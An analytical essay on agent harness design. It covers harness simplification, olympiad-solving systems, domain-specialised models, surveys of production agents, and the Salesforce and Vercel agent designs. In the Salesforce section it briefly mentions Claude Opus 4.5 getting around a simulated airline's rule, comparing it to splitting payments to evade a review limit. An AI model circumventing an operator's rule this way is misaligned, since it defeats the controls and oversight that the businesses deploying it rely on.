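Anthropic's staff disagree about when this happened. Prabaker attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6, one model later than in the written account. The disagreement matters little to users of current models, but it shows how informal the evidence is.

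Next the engineer cut the harness back drastically. The results got worse, but so many parts were gone that it was hard to tell which had mattered. The engineer went back to removing one part at a time, although the article gives only judgments made by inspection, not scores.

Opus 4.6 was released during this work and could build for over two hours without dividing the job into sprints. The engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluator from the end of each sprint to the end of the build. A music production program made this way took about four hours and cost $124. The game maker cost more, but it was a different application, so the saving can't be credited to the simpler harness.

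The planner stayed because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. This is weaker evidence for a planner than it seems, because users may not want the extra features. The request for a game maker named four features, and the planner expanded the list to sixteen, including music and an AI assistant for drawing characters. Some users would be delighted, but others would resent paying for the additions. A planner that decides how large the product should be is guessing what the user wants, and a short conversation with the user might be a better way to find out.

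The engineer kept the evaluator because it caught features that the generator had left half-built. On the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The engineer found that the evaluator was a waste of money on work that Opus 4.6 did reliably alone, but still useful on work near the limit of the model's ability. A better model moves that limit, so a company would have to keep checking which jobs still need an evaluator.

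The engineer also added instructions to the prompt on how to build the AI agent that each application was supposed to contain. Claude had built these agents badly without the instructions, probably because the subject was too new to appear much in its training data. The instructions supplied knowledge that the model lacked, even as another part of the harness was becoming unnecessary.

These observations come from one developer and cover only a few applications. They are good evidence that someone could remove resets and sprints and still get working software, but weak evidence of how much the remaining parts contribute. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells both the models and the tools for building harnesses around them.

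### Components that better models use better

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) concludes from the resets that every harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. It calls the leftover resets "dead weight". Outdated parts can also do damage. Wilson described an earlier harness that listed hundreds of features at the start, which forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

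The same article gives an example of the opposite. Compaction is a general component that lets a model keep working by condensing its own history. Anthropic tested it on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that rise comes from better searching, but a larger budget helped only the newer models, apparently because they were better at choosing what to remember. A developer who had tested compaction only on Sonnet 4.5 might have discarded it.

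Security controls may need to become stricter as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran the agent's code in the same place as the passwords and access keys for other services. Anthropic could have given the agent keys with limited powers, but decided that this relied on a guess about what Claude couldn't do with a limited key, and that the guess would get less safe with each model. It moved the keys out of the agent's reach instead.

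The resets and sprints compensated for things a model did badly, and such parts can become unnecessary when a model does those things well. Other parts have different purposes, like the kitchenware shop's wedding rule or its supervisor's approval of large refunds, so a history of such removals can't show that every part will become unnecessary. None of the contests or applications in these histories tested parts like the wedding rule or the refund approval.

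Reports of removals are probably also a biased sample, because deleting a component without making anything worse makes a better article than having to put it back. The Anthropic engineer, however, reported both outcomes.

### From AlphaProof to general models

The early AI systems for mathematics were some of the most specialised. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six problems for school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry and combined a language model with a program that deduces facts about a diagram. Together they solved four problems, enough for a silver medal. Willison notes that people first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand.

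A year later, general language models did better without translation or Lean. OpenAI's model read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and solved five of the six, with no tools or internet access. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, said the result came from general reinforcement learning and more computation while the model works, "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, members of Wei's team said they had deliberately looked for methods that might work outside mathematics.

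Google also reached gold level in 2025 with a version of Gemini that used no tools. But Google had given this model a collection of good solutions and put general hints about olympiad problems into its instructions, which is the kind of help a skill provides. The result is therefore strong evidence that a special proving program is unnecessary, and weaker evidence about whether a general model needs written advice.

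Smaller or less capable models still depended on a designed procedure. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes SU-01, a compact model that scored 21 out of 42 points on the 2025 problems when it wrote its answers directly. With added search and self-correction, it scored 35, exactly the gold-medal cutoff.

DeepSeek's Speciale also needed more structure for proofs than for programs. For the programming olympiad, DeepSeek could generate many answers and discard those that failed the sample tests. Proofs in ordinary language have no such tests, so DeepSeek had the model write a proof, grade it and revise it until the model gave the proof full marks or ran out of attempts.

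NVIDIA used a larger version of this loop for the 2026 olympiad, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). Three versions of its model proposed proofs, a panel of models scored and criticised them, and the system revised the best for up to eight rounds, stopping early if the whole panel accepted a proof. A second stage then used more computation to judge the finalists again and decide which proof to submit.

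These loops separate writing from judging, as GenCluster's tournament and Anthropic's evaluator do. The prompts and training may be specific to mathematics, but very little else in this arrangement is. A general harness could include a separate judge and let the model decide when to call it.

By the summer of 2026, olympiad scores no longer distinguished the best systems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu both reported perfect scores, according to the news site InternetUA (2026), and an investor who tried the problems on four other systems reported 42 out of 42 for each.

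### Checking proofs of research problems

Research problems are harder to judge than olympiad problems, because nobody has the answer. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from a project called First Proof. OpenAI at first thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, but concluded it was wrong after the project's official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians. Based on feedback from experts, it believed at least five of the other attempts were likely to be correct.

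Lean removes most of this uncertainty. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any referee to read, but a computer can check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

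Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. A person still has to read the definitions and axioms to check that, which is a far smaller task than reading the proof. Writing the tests for a learned skill is similar work, since both require someone to decide what counts as a correct answer.

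## Models trained for one domain

Developers can also tailor an agent to one domain by training its model for that domain. This was part of OpenAI's approach with o1-ioi, which received extra training in programming. A company might train its own model because it expects better work, or because a small specialized model costs less to run than a large general one.

### Three ways to train a specialist

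The most expensive way to build a model for one domain is to train it from scratch on text from that domain, such as financial news or hospital notes. The model picks up the field's vocabulary and facts by learning to predict the text. Fine-tuning is cheaper. It trains an existing model to imitate good answers, which a person or another model has to write first. The third way is reinforcement learning, for which the developer has to supply tasks and a way to score the results.

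In a field like medicine, the hard part of training is scoring the model's answers, because a computer can't test them by running them. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes three stages of reinforcement learning for a medical model. The first used fixed rules to reward sound reasoning, the second scored answers against rubrics, and the third trained the model on consultations lasting several turns.

### Early specialists against GPT-4

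Bloomberg, the financial data company, took the first route. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes its model, which has 50 billion parameters and was tested on five public sets of finance tasks and twelve of the company's own. The model did significantly better on finance than earlier models. But training it took more than half as much computation as training GPT-3, and GPT-4 came out the same month as the paper. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reported that general models already beat fine-tuned ones on some tasks, though they still failed on others.

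General models won more clearly on medical exams. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) explains its three parts. The software finds solved questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 reasons step by step, following reasoning examples it wrote earlier. The software then repeats the question with the answer options reordered and combines the answers.

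With Medprompt, GPT-4 had the best results on all nine medical benchmarks in the comparison. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model. Medprompt contains no medical instructions, but it gives GPT-4 worked medical questions to copy from.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found the opposite for work on hospital notes. Models of only 345 million parameters, trained on such notes and then fine-tuned for each task, did substantially better than much larger general models given only prompts. A general model had probably seen far less text like these notes than like exam material, because hospital notes are mostly private and exam material is widely published.

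### Specialised clinical tools in 2026

Two studies in June 2026 compared OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool for doctors, with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

The first came from Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that they compared OpenEvidence and a rival tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 benchmark questions, graded by a panel of AI models, and on 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, graded by physicians. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, objecting that the general models could have seen the benchmark answers in training and that the researchers had wanted to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and says the team made the required disclosures.

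Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, ran a larger test with doctors. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare answers two at a time, without knowing which system wrote them. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty. The score is

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

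so a system that wins as often as it loses scores zero. These are the results for doctors who saw the answers without citations:

| Judged on | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7% | −2.1% | −1.5% | −21.1% |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6% | +3.5% | −13.7% | −19.4% |
| Quality of sources | +38.8% | −2.7% | −14.1% | −22.1% |
| Ease of checking | +26.2% | +0.5% | −8.6% | −18.0% |
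| Completeness | +30.9% | +3.1% | −3.8% | −30.2% |

OpenEvidence had a large stake in the result. It supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. However, none of the researchers work for it, and they analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. Still, its lead in accuracy held among physicians who didn't use OpenEvidence (+22.6%) and when its answer was shorter (+17.2%). The lead in source quality is harder to interpret, because the physicians had to judge the sources from the wording of the answers.

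Each kind of tool did well on questions from its own users. According to Feng and colleagues, the real queries in the NYU study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. The source of the questions can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because OpenEvidence also won their comparison on HealthBench, a public benchmark on which it had lost in the NYU study. The two studies used different graders, scoring methods and versions of the general models.

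Neither study shows what medical training contributes. OpenEvidence is a complete product with its own sources and style of answer. The general models in Feng and colleagues' test could search the web but had little prompting for clinical work. A fairer test of the model itself would give a general model the same sources and instructions as OpenEvidence.

A later benchmark from researchers at Chinese hospitals and universities suggests that knowing the facts is no longer the main difficulty. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models and two medical systems in Chinese. All ten answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions on medical guidelines correctly, but the best earned only 45% of the available points when it had to interpret a real laboratory report without being told the problem.

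The medical systems came first and second overall, but their order depended on the task. On short cases with a stated question, Baichuan-M4, a successor to Baichuan-M2, scored 66%, while OpenEvidence came seventh with 36%. On the laboratory reports, OpenEvidence led with 45%, while Baichuan-M4 scored 37% and the general model Kimi-K3 scored 35%.

To earn many of the points on the laboratory reports, a model had to state the relevant rule and name a source, often a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation. A general model could reach the right conclusion and still lose those points. Asking for the rule and source in the prompt might have recovered some of them, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't give the general models a search tool, so this comparison too can't separate the effect of training from that of access to information.

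### What each stage of training added in programming contests

The effect of training is easier to see in NVIDIA's contest models, because Ficek and colleagues measured the same model after each stage. They started with two of the company's general models, Nano and Ultra. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model from another company, wrote worked solutions to 22,000 contest problems. The team fine-tuned Nano on 1.2 million of these solutions and Ultra on about 478,000. They then trained Nano with reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, rewarding only programs that earned full marks.

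The table shows results when each model submits one program per problem. The olympiad column gives scores out of 600, and the other two give the share of problems solved.

| Model | 2025 olympiad (IOI) | 2025 university finals (ICPC) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, before contest training | 130 | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano, fine-tuned | 280 | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| Nano, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 291 | 51.0% | 71.6% |
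| Ultra, before contest training | 273 | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra, fine-tuned | 304 | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher | 332 | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2, another general model | 396 | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Fine-tuning raised Nano's olympiad score by 150 points, and reinforcement learning added only 11 more. When Ficek and colleagues skipped fine-tuning, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score from 130 to about 149. They suggest two reasons for the small gains: the model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, and a single reward at the end of a very long attempt doesn't show which part of the reasoning was good.

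GenCorrect, the loop that feeds official scores back to the model, added more than reinforcement learning did. Choosing among many programs in the first round raised Nano's score from 291 points to 361, and four more rounds with feedback raised it to 468.

Before any contest training, Ultra beat the fully trained Nano on two of the three tests, and one pass of fine-tuning put it ahead on the third, the olympiad. Ultra had no reinforcement learning on contest problems, but its starting version had already been through reinforcement learning on other tasks with checkable answers, so its scores don't show that a model can do without that kind of training.

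Much of what Nano learned came from imitating a general model, which still beat it on both contests. The choice of teacher also mattered. One version of Ultra learned from GLM-5.2 and scored about 356 on the olympiad, while another learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and scored 304. A company that trains a specialist this way may therefore have to repeat the work whenever a better teacher appears.

For NVIDIA, the main benefit was lower cost. The trained Nano slightly outscored the untrained Ultra on the olympiad with roughly an eighteenth of the computation per token, since Nano uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and Ultra uses about 55 billion. Fine-tuning Nano took 64 of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Frontier models remain well ahead on quality, as the perfect olympiad scores of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra show. NVIDIA has an interest in the result because it sells the chips that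 other companies would need to train their own specialist models.

### Whether training in one domain helps in others

These contest models were trained on the kind of problem they were tested on. A general agent also needs methods that work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested whether training in one domain helps in others, using Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains. They trained copies of one model by reinforcement learning, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain, and tested every copy in all six.

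Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores in logic, reading tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do) rose substantially only with training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues think the first three improved more easily because the model's earlier training had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training of almost any kind could bring that knowledge out. Even in those subjects, scores on the hardest tests rose much less with training from other domains.

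A model trained on all six domains did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model, trained on the full collection, scored 39%. Three similar models, trained mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less.

Agents show the same pattern more strongly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one of five simulated environments and tested them in the other four. The table shows the larger of their two models' gains in percentage points.

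| Training environment | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Some methods did carry over. Practice at searching raised the shopping score by 18 points, because the agent had learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request. But practice in BabyAI cut the shopping score from 29% to 10%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list.

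*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) provides the best evidence for broad transfer. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. The model's terminal score rose by 14.2 points, and without further training it also improved by 11.5 points on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on tool calls. However, the model predicted what an environment would do, whereas an agent must also decide what to do in it. The model was also larger than those of Xi and colleagues. Either difference could explain why more of the training transferred.

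### Many specialisms in one model

Even if training mostly helps in the domain where it took place, a model can become general by training in many domains. Xi and colleagues found that an agent trained on shopping and then on the crafting game scored 82.5% on the game, slightly above an agent trained only on the game. Learning the game barely changed the first agent's shopping score.

DeepSeek builds its general models in a similar way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, including mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. Each expert goes through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and adjusts its word choices towards the relevant expert's.

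This method copies practised skills well but can weaken others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters. The combined models reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on problems like those in the training data, but scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from on harder mathematics problems unlike that data.

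Skills learned separately also didn't always combine. One model improved at both programming and long documents, but it was no better than before training on programming tasks that involved long documents. Wang and colleagues eliminated the losses on harder mathematics by using both a stronger teacher and broader training data. A large AI company can afford both, so its models may have less of this problem than the small model in the experiment.

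Chase claims that somebody has to build domain-specific planning. A general agent may do well at programming because its developer built thousands of programming tasks and tests and used them to train the model. In that case, the AI company still did domain-specific work, but did it once for all its customers. For them the agent is general in practice, since they can use it unchanged for many jobs. They have less reason to expect good planning on a job unlike any in its training, or one that combines familiar skills in an unfamiliar way.

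The kitchenware shop's general customer service needs are probably well covered, because many companies share them. The shop could add the wedding rule by fine-tuning a model on its past decisions, but a skill would be much easier to change.

### When a small specialist is worth its cost

Small specialist models can come close to much larger models on narrow work. One example is MedGemma, Google's family of medical models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version and the most expensive model it was compared with. The larger models often did better, but MedGemma beat some much larger general models on medical images and lost little of its general ability.

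In *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2%. MedGemma was better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but on management plans, which require more open-ended reasoning, it scored 81.7% to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 96.2%. Not all medical models do this well. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The medical and general models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless.

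The job closest to the shop's is sorting patients' messages at an online hospital. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports that a model with 0.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the hospital's own messages, beat both a general model with 7 billion and a larger medical one. The small model had learned the hospital's administrative rules from examples, while the others had no training on its data. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. Giving the larger models the hospital's rules and some sorted messages in the prompt would show how much of the gap came from missing local knowledge.

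Whether such a model saves money depends mainly on volume:

requests needed to break even = cost of training / saving per request

Suppose a retailer spends £20,000 collecting examples and training a small model to sort customers' messages, and each message then costs 1p instead of 5p. The retailer breaks even after 500,000 messages (£20,000 / £0.04). A large retailer might receive that many in a few months, but the kitchenware shop never will.

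Falling prices for general models can also eliminate the saving. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fall tenfold each year. At that rate, the general model would cost 0.5p per message after a year, half the price of the retailer's own model if that still cost 1p to run. The retailer would then have to recover its £20,000 within the first year, and if its categories changed in that time, it would have to collect new examples and retrain the model.

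## How deployed agents divide the planning

Every company that deploys an agent has to decide how much of the planning to leave to the model. In 2024 Chase saw that engineers were doing much of the planning for production agents themselves, and a larger study found the same a year later.

### Twenty interviews and 86 survey responses

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems had reached production or a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages come from far fewer than 86 answers.

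| Finding | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Developers set the sequence of tasks in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| Team uses a model without further training | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
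| Team has no fixed set of test cases | 15 of 20 | Interviews |

One of the 16 workflows helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each task but can't change the order. Only one of the 20 agents explores freely, and it works in an isolated environment where automated tests check its changes before they go live.

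The number of steps an agent takes before a person can intervene doesn't show whether the agent chose those steps. Pan and colleagues sometimes treat a low count as a sign of a fixed workflow, but an agent could choose all eight of its steps and then stop for approval.

The teams said they used workflows because they wanted control, reliable behaviour and review by experts. They limited the number of steps because hard problems, inconsistent plans and delays made long runs risky. Many had also adapted an existing business process.

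The teams avoided training models mainly because of the upkeep. Training takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it when the provider releases a new model. Two teams said ordinary models already met their needs. But prompts and harnesses need upkeep too. One team kept old models running beside new ones because its agent depended on how the old ones behaved.

These percentages are rough. With 60 answers, chance could move the 68% by about 12 points either way. The researchers also found many participants through their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The study ended in November 2025, and many engineers felt that agents had begun to work that Christmas. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the figures as fixed rates.

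Even a perfect survey could show only what companies use. Fourteen agents worked without extra training, so those jobs didn't need it. Sixteen workflows also worked, but a general agent might have done those jobs equally well. To find out, a team would have to run both designs on the same cases, and most of these teams had no fixed set of cases. The sample also leaves out agents that failed before reaching users, so it can't show which design fails more often.

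### Newer surveys

Studies from 2026 measure different things, so they can't show whether companies have since given models more of the planning. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a tool for building automations with little code. Only a small fraction contained an explicit step for human approval, but in an industry survey that PPC Land reported, only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval.

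Both results may be right. The n8n study covers published workflows, some of which may never have run in a business, and a person can check an output even if the workflow has no step for it. The 4% is self-reported, and teams may report more oversight than they practise.

Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, reports that 57% of organisations use agents for "multi-stage workflows". The stages may follow a fixed order or one the model chose, so this figure doesn't show who does the planning. Anthropic sells the models that many such agents use.

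*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), based on 20 interviews with people who build software-engineering agents, found that teams still have to maintain their agents as the underlying models change.

### Salesforce moved decisions into code

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents on top of its customer management software. In the first version, the model made every decision. It interpreted the customer's message, chose an action and wrote the reply, which took at least three model calls. Nothing forced it to complete the steps in order.

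Some companies using Salesforce's Agentforce found that it skipped steps. Vivint, a home security company, told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the agent didn't. The blog Cygnus Alpha reports that Vivint used Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers, and that Salesforce's chief technology officer acknowledged that models began to omit instructions when given more than eight. Sanjna Parulekar, a Salesforce marketing executive, said "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*.

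Salesforce's Agent Script is a language in which developers mark which instructions run as code and which go to the model. Winkelmeyer (2025) announced it as a pilot in October 2025, and the new Agentforce became generally available in February 2026.

Salesforce explains the design with a bank transfer. The model asks the customer for the two accounts and the amount. Code then checks that all three are present and that the amount is within a limit. Until those checks succeed, the code leaves the transfer tool off the list of tools the model receives, so the model can't call it. If the amount is too high, the model explains the customer's options.

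One of those options is to split the payment into several smaller transfers. If the limit is meant to make someone review large payments, splitting them defeats that purpose, much as Claude Opus 4.5 got around the simulated airline's rule. The code can enforce the limit on each transfer, but the bank still has to decide what the limit is for.

Code in Agent Script can also fail to run. Developers can add checks that run after the model's turn, but Salesforce warns that the software skips them if the model shows an action's output directly to the customer. A developer who doesn't know this could have a compulsory step skipped, as Vivint did.

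The public case for the change relies mainly on examples like these, not on scores for the two designs. Salesforce also benefits from the conclusion, since its *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) argues that models alone can't make agents dependable enough for businesses and offers the company's own applications as the source of the fixed logic. Salesforce disputes that it has lost faith in models, calling that account an oversimplification, according to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*.

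### Vercel removed its special tools

Vercel, which hosts websites and makes tools for building AI software, took the opposite approach with d0, an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The first version had about 18 specialised tools and a carefully engineered prompt. In *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, Qu describes this version as fragile, slow and in constant need of maintenance.

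Vercel replaced its agent's specialized tools with general command-line access. Claude Opus 4.5 could then search the files that define the company's data and work out for itself how to answer. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), success rose from 80% to 100%, and the agent ran 3.5 times as fast with 37% fewer tokens.

The test had only five queries, so the rise from 80% to 100% reflects one more correct answer. According to an AI Council talk notice, d0 handles over 1,200 requests a day, so Vercel had plenty of material for a larger test. The gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Vercel uses the story to promote its AI SDK, the toolkit it used to build d0.

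GitHub, the code-sharing site, saw a similar improvement in its assistant Copilot. After it cut the default tools from 40 to 13, success rates rose on two software benchmarks. But it also changed how Copilot selects tools, so the smaller set may not explain all of the improvement.

Some data tasks suit a specialised tool better than a command line. In a test republished by VibeVibe, an agent that wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language, did better on structured data than one limited to the command line. The command-line agent had trouble combining several tables, which SQL does easily. Although SQL is specialised, models handle it well because so much public code uses it.

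| | Salesforce's Agentforce | Vercel's d0 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Customer service and transactions for many companies | Questions from Vercel's own staff |
| Change | Order of steps and checks moved into code | Special tools replaced by a command line |
| Published evidence | Customers' experiences | Five test queries |
| Likely result of an error | A missed step or a wrong payment | A wrong figure in an answer |
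| Company's interest | Sells the platform that holds the code | Promotes its toolkit for building agents |

Both companies may have chosen well. Vercel could let the model plan freely because d0 only reads data and has read-only access to the database. That restriction is a small piece of fixed code. Vercel removed the tools that prescribed how the model looked things up, but it kept its local knowledge, since the new agent depends on well-documented data definitions.

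### Reasons that don't depend on the model's ability

A company can sort its reasons for keeping a fixed step or an approval by asking which would still apply if the model never made a mistake. Vivint's problem would disappear, because such a model would send every survey. Most of the reasons Pan and colleagues heard would also weaken. When they asked about the biggest challenge in development, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. This suggests companies restricted agents in 2025 mainly because the agents weren't reliable enough. But a team with a working approval step might not list governance as a challenge.

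Audit could remain a reason to write some rules in code. Salesforce argues that a regulated company has to show that it followed a particular process for a particular transaction, and that "the agent decided" won't satisfy a compliance review. A harness can record everything an agent does, with or without coded rules, but code also lets an auditor read a rule before it runs and know that it will treat identical cases identically. A very good model might be as consistent, but the auditor would have to infer that from past cases.

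Liability also stays with the company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice that its website's chatbot had given about bereavement fares. Better models should make such mistakes rarer, but the company will still pay for the ones that happen. It may therefore prefer a simple rule it can defend, even if a method it can't explain would give better results on average.

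Security is similar. In *Agentforce's Agent Script*, Elijah ben Izzy calls the best models extremely strong at following instructions, but still wants code to control authentication and permissions. A customer-service agent reads messages from strangers, some of whom will try to trick it. Controls that the model can't override protect the company even when the trick works.

Cost is a weaker reason to use a workflow. A workflow makes a known number of model calls, while a general agent might need three for one request and forty for the next, so a company that charges a fixed price per request may prefer a workflow. But it could instead cap a general agent's calls and send unfinished cases to a person, which limits the cost without fixing the order of steps. Cost matters more for large volumes of cheap work, but the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said running costs were negligible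 compared with the wages of the doctors and engineers whose time the agents saved.

The most lasting reason for dividing the planning is to keep a person in charge of exceptions. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes agents that help run recommendation systems at the scale of Tencent, the Chinese technology company. An agent may analyse a problem and propose overriding a setting, but an operator decides. This review takes 40 to 80 hours a month, about a quarter to half of a full-time job, and each new line of business takes another three to six person-months of engineering. A company that spends this much staff time could reasonably ask which decisions still need a person.

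Some approvals exist only because nobody has reconsidered them. Neely (2026) calls such rules "habit wearing a compliance badge" in a consultant's essay, *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. The kitchenware shop's £200 limit could be one of these. The shop might raise it to £500 if the supervisor has approved every large refund for two years. But if she sometimes refuses because she knows something about the customer, the approval uses information that the agent lacks.

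Apart from the wish for predictable cost, few of these reasons require a company to fix the whole order of work. A company can log an agent's actions, lock a tool, cap spending and require approval at a given step while otherwise letting the agent plan for itself.

### Is coding typical?

Much of the evidence for general agents comes from programming, where they have been most successful. Haldar argues in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that this success is a poor guide to other work. Programmers can run their code and see at once whether it works, and they have published their methods in great detail. The people who build the models also use them to program, so they notice and fix the models' faults. Haldar says that experts in most other fields have not written down much of what they know, and that most businesses that want agents actually need better workflows.

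The interviews by Pan and colleagues support the point about checking. The coding agents they studied could use compilers and tests, but most of the other agents had no quick, automatic way to detect mistakes. The insurance agent's developers might learn of a mistake only when someone lost money or a patient's approval came late.

A company outside programming can write down some of the unwritten knowledge that Haldar sees as an obstacle, but a skill won't remove Haldar's other obstacle, that nobody can check the result quickly. Coding is also harder to check than the argument suggests, since Anthropic's application harness kept an evaluator to catch features that looked finished but didn't work.

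In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They asked agents built on leading models to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the test with newer models and harnesses.

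The best contrary evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well as checkable ones. In METR's original tests, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

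METR's tests also show that the models are still far behind people on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are improving at open-ended work but are still weaker at it than at checkable tasks. It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because the two kinds of task have no common scale. METR can measure checkable tasks in hours of human work, but a panel's opinion of an evaluation design doesn't convert into hours.

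These tests also concern research, where nobody knows in advance which idea will succeed. Most office work is much less open-ended. The refunds manager can tell in seconds whether the agent handled the mixer correctly, even though no program can. In work like this, an agent can get feedback from people, which is slower and more expensive than a test suite but still usable.

Anthropic suggests that what happens in Claude Code may preview the future of other knowledge work. Vercel's agent is a small example, since its data definitions were already in files that a model could search much as it searches code. The shop could also put its conventions in files, but no error message would appear if the agent sent the couple's £240 to the guest.
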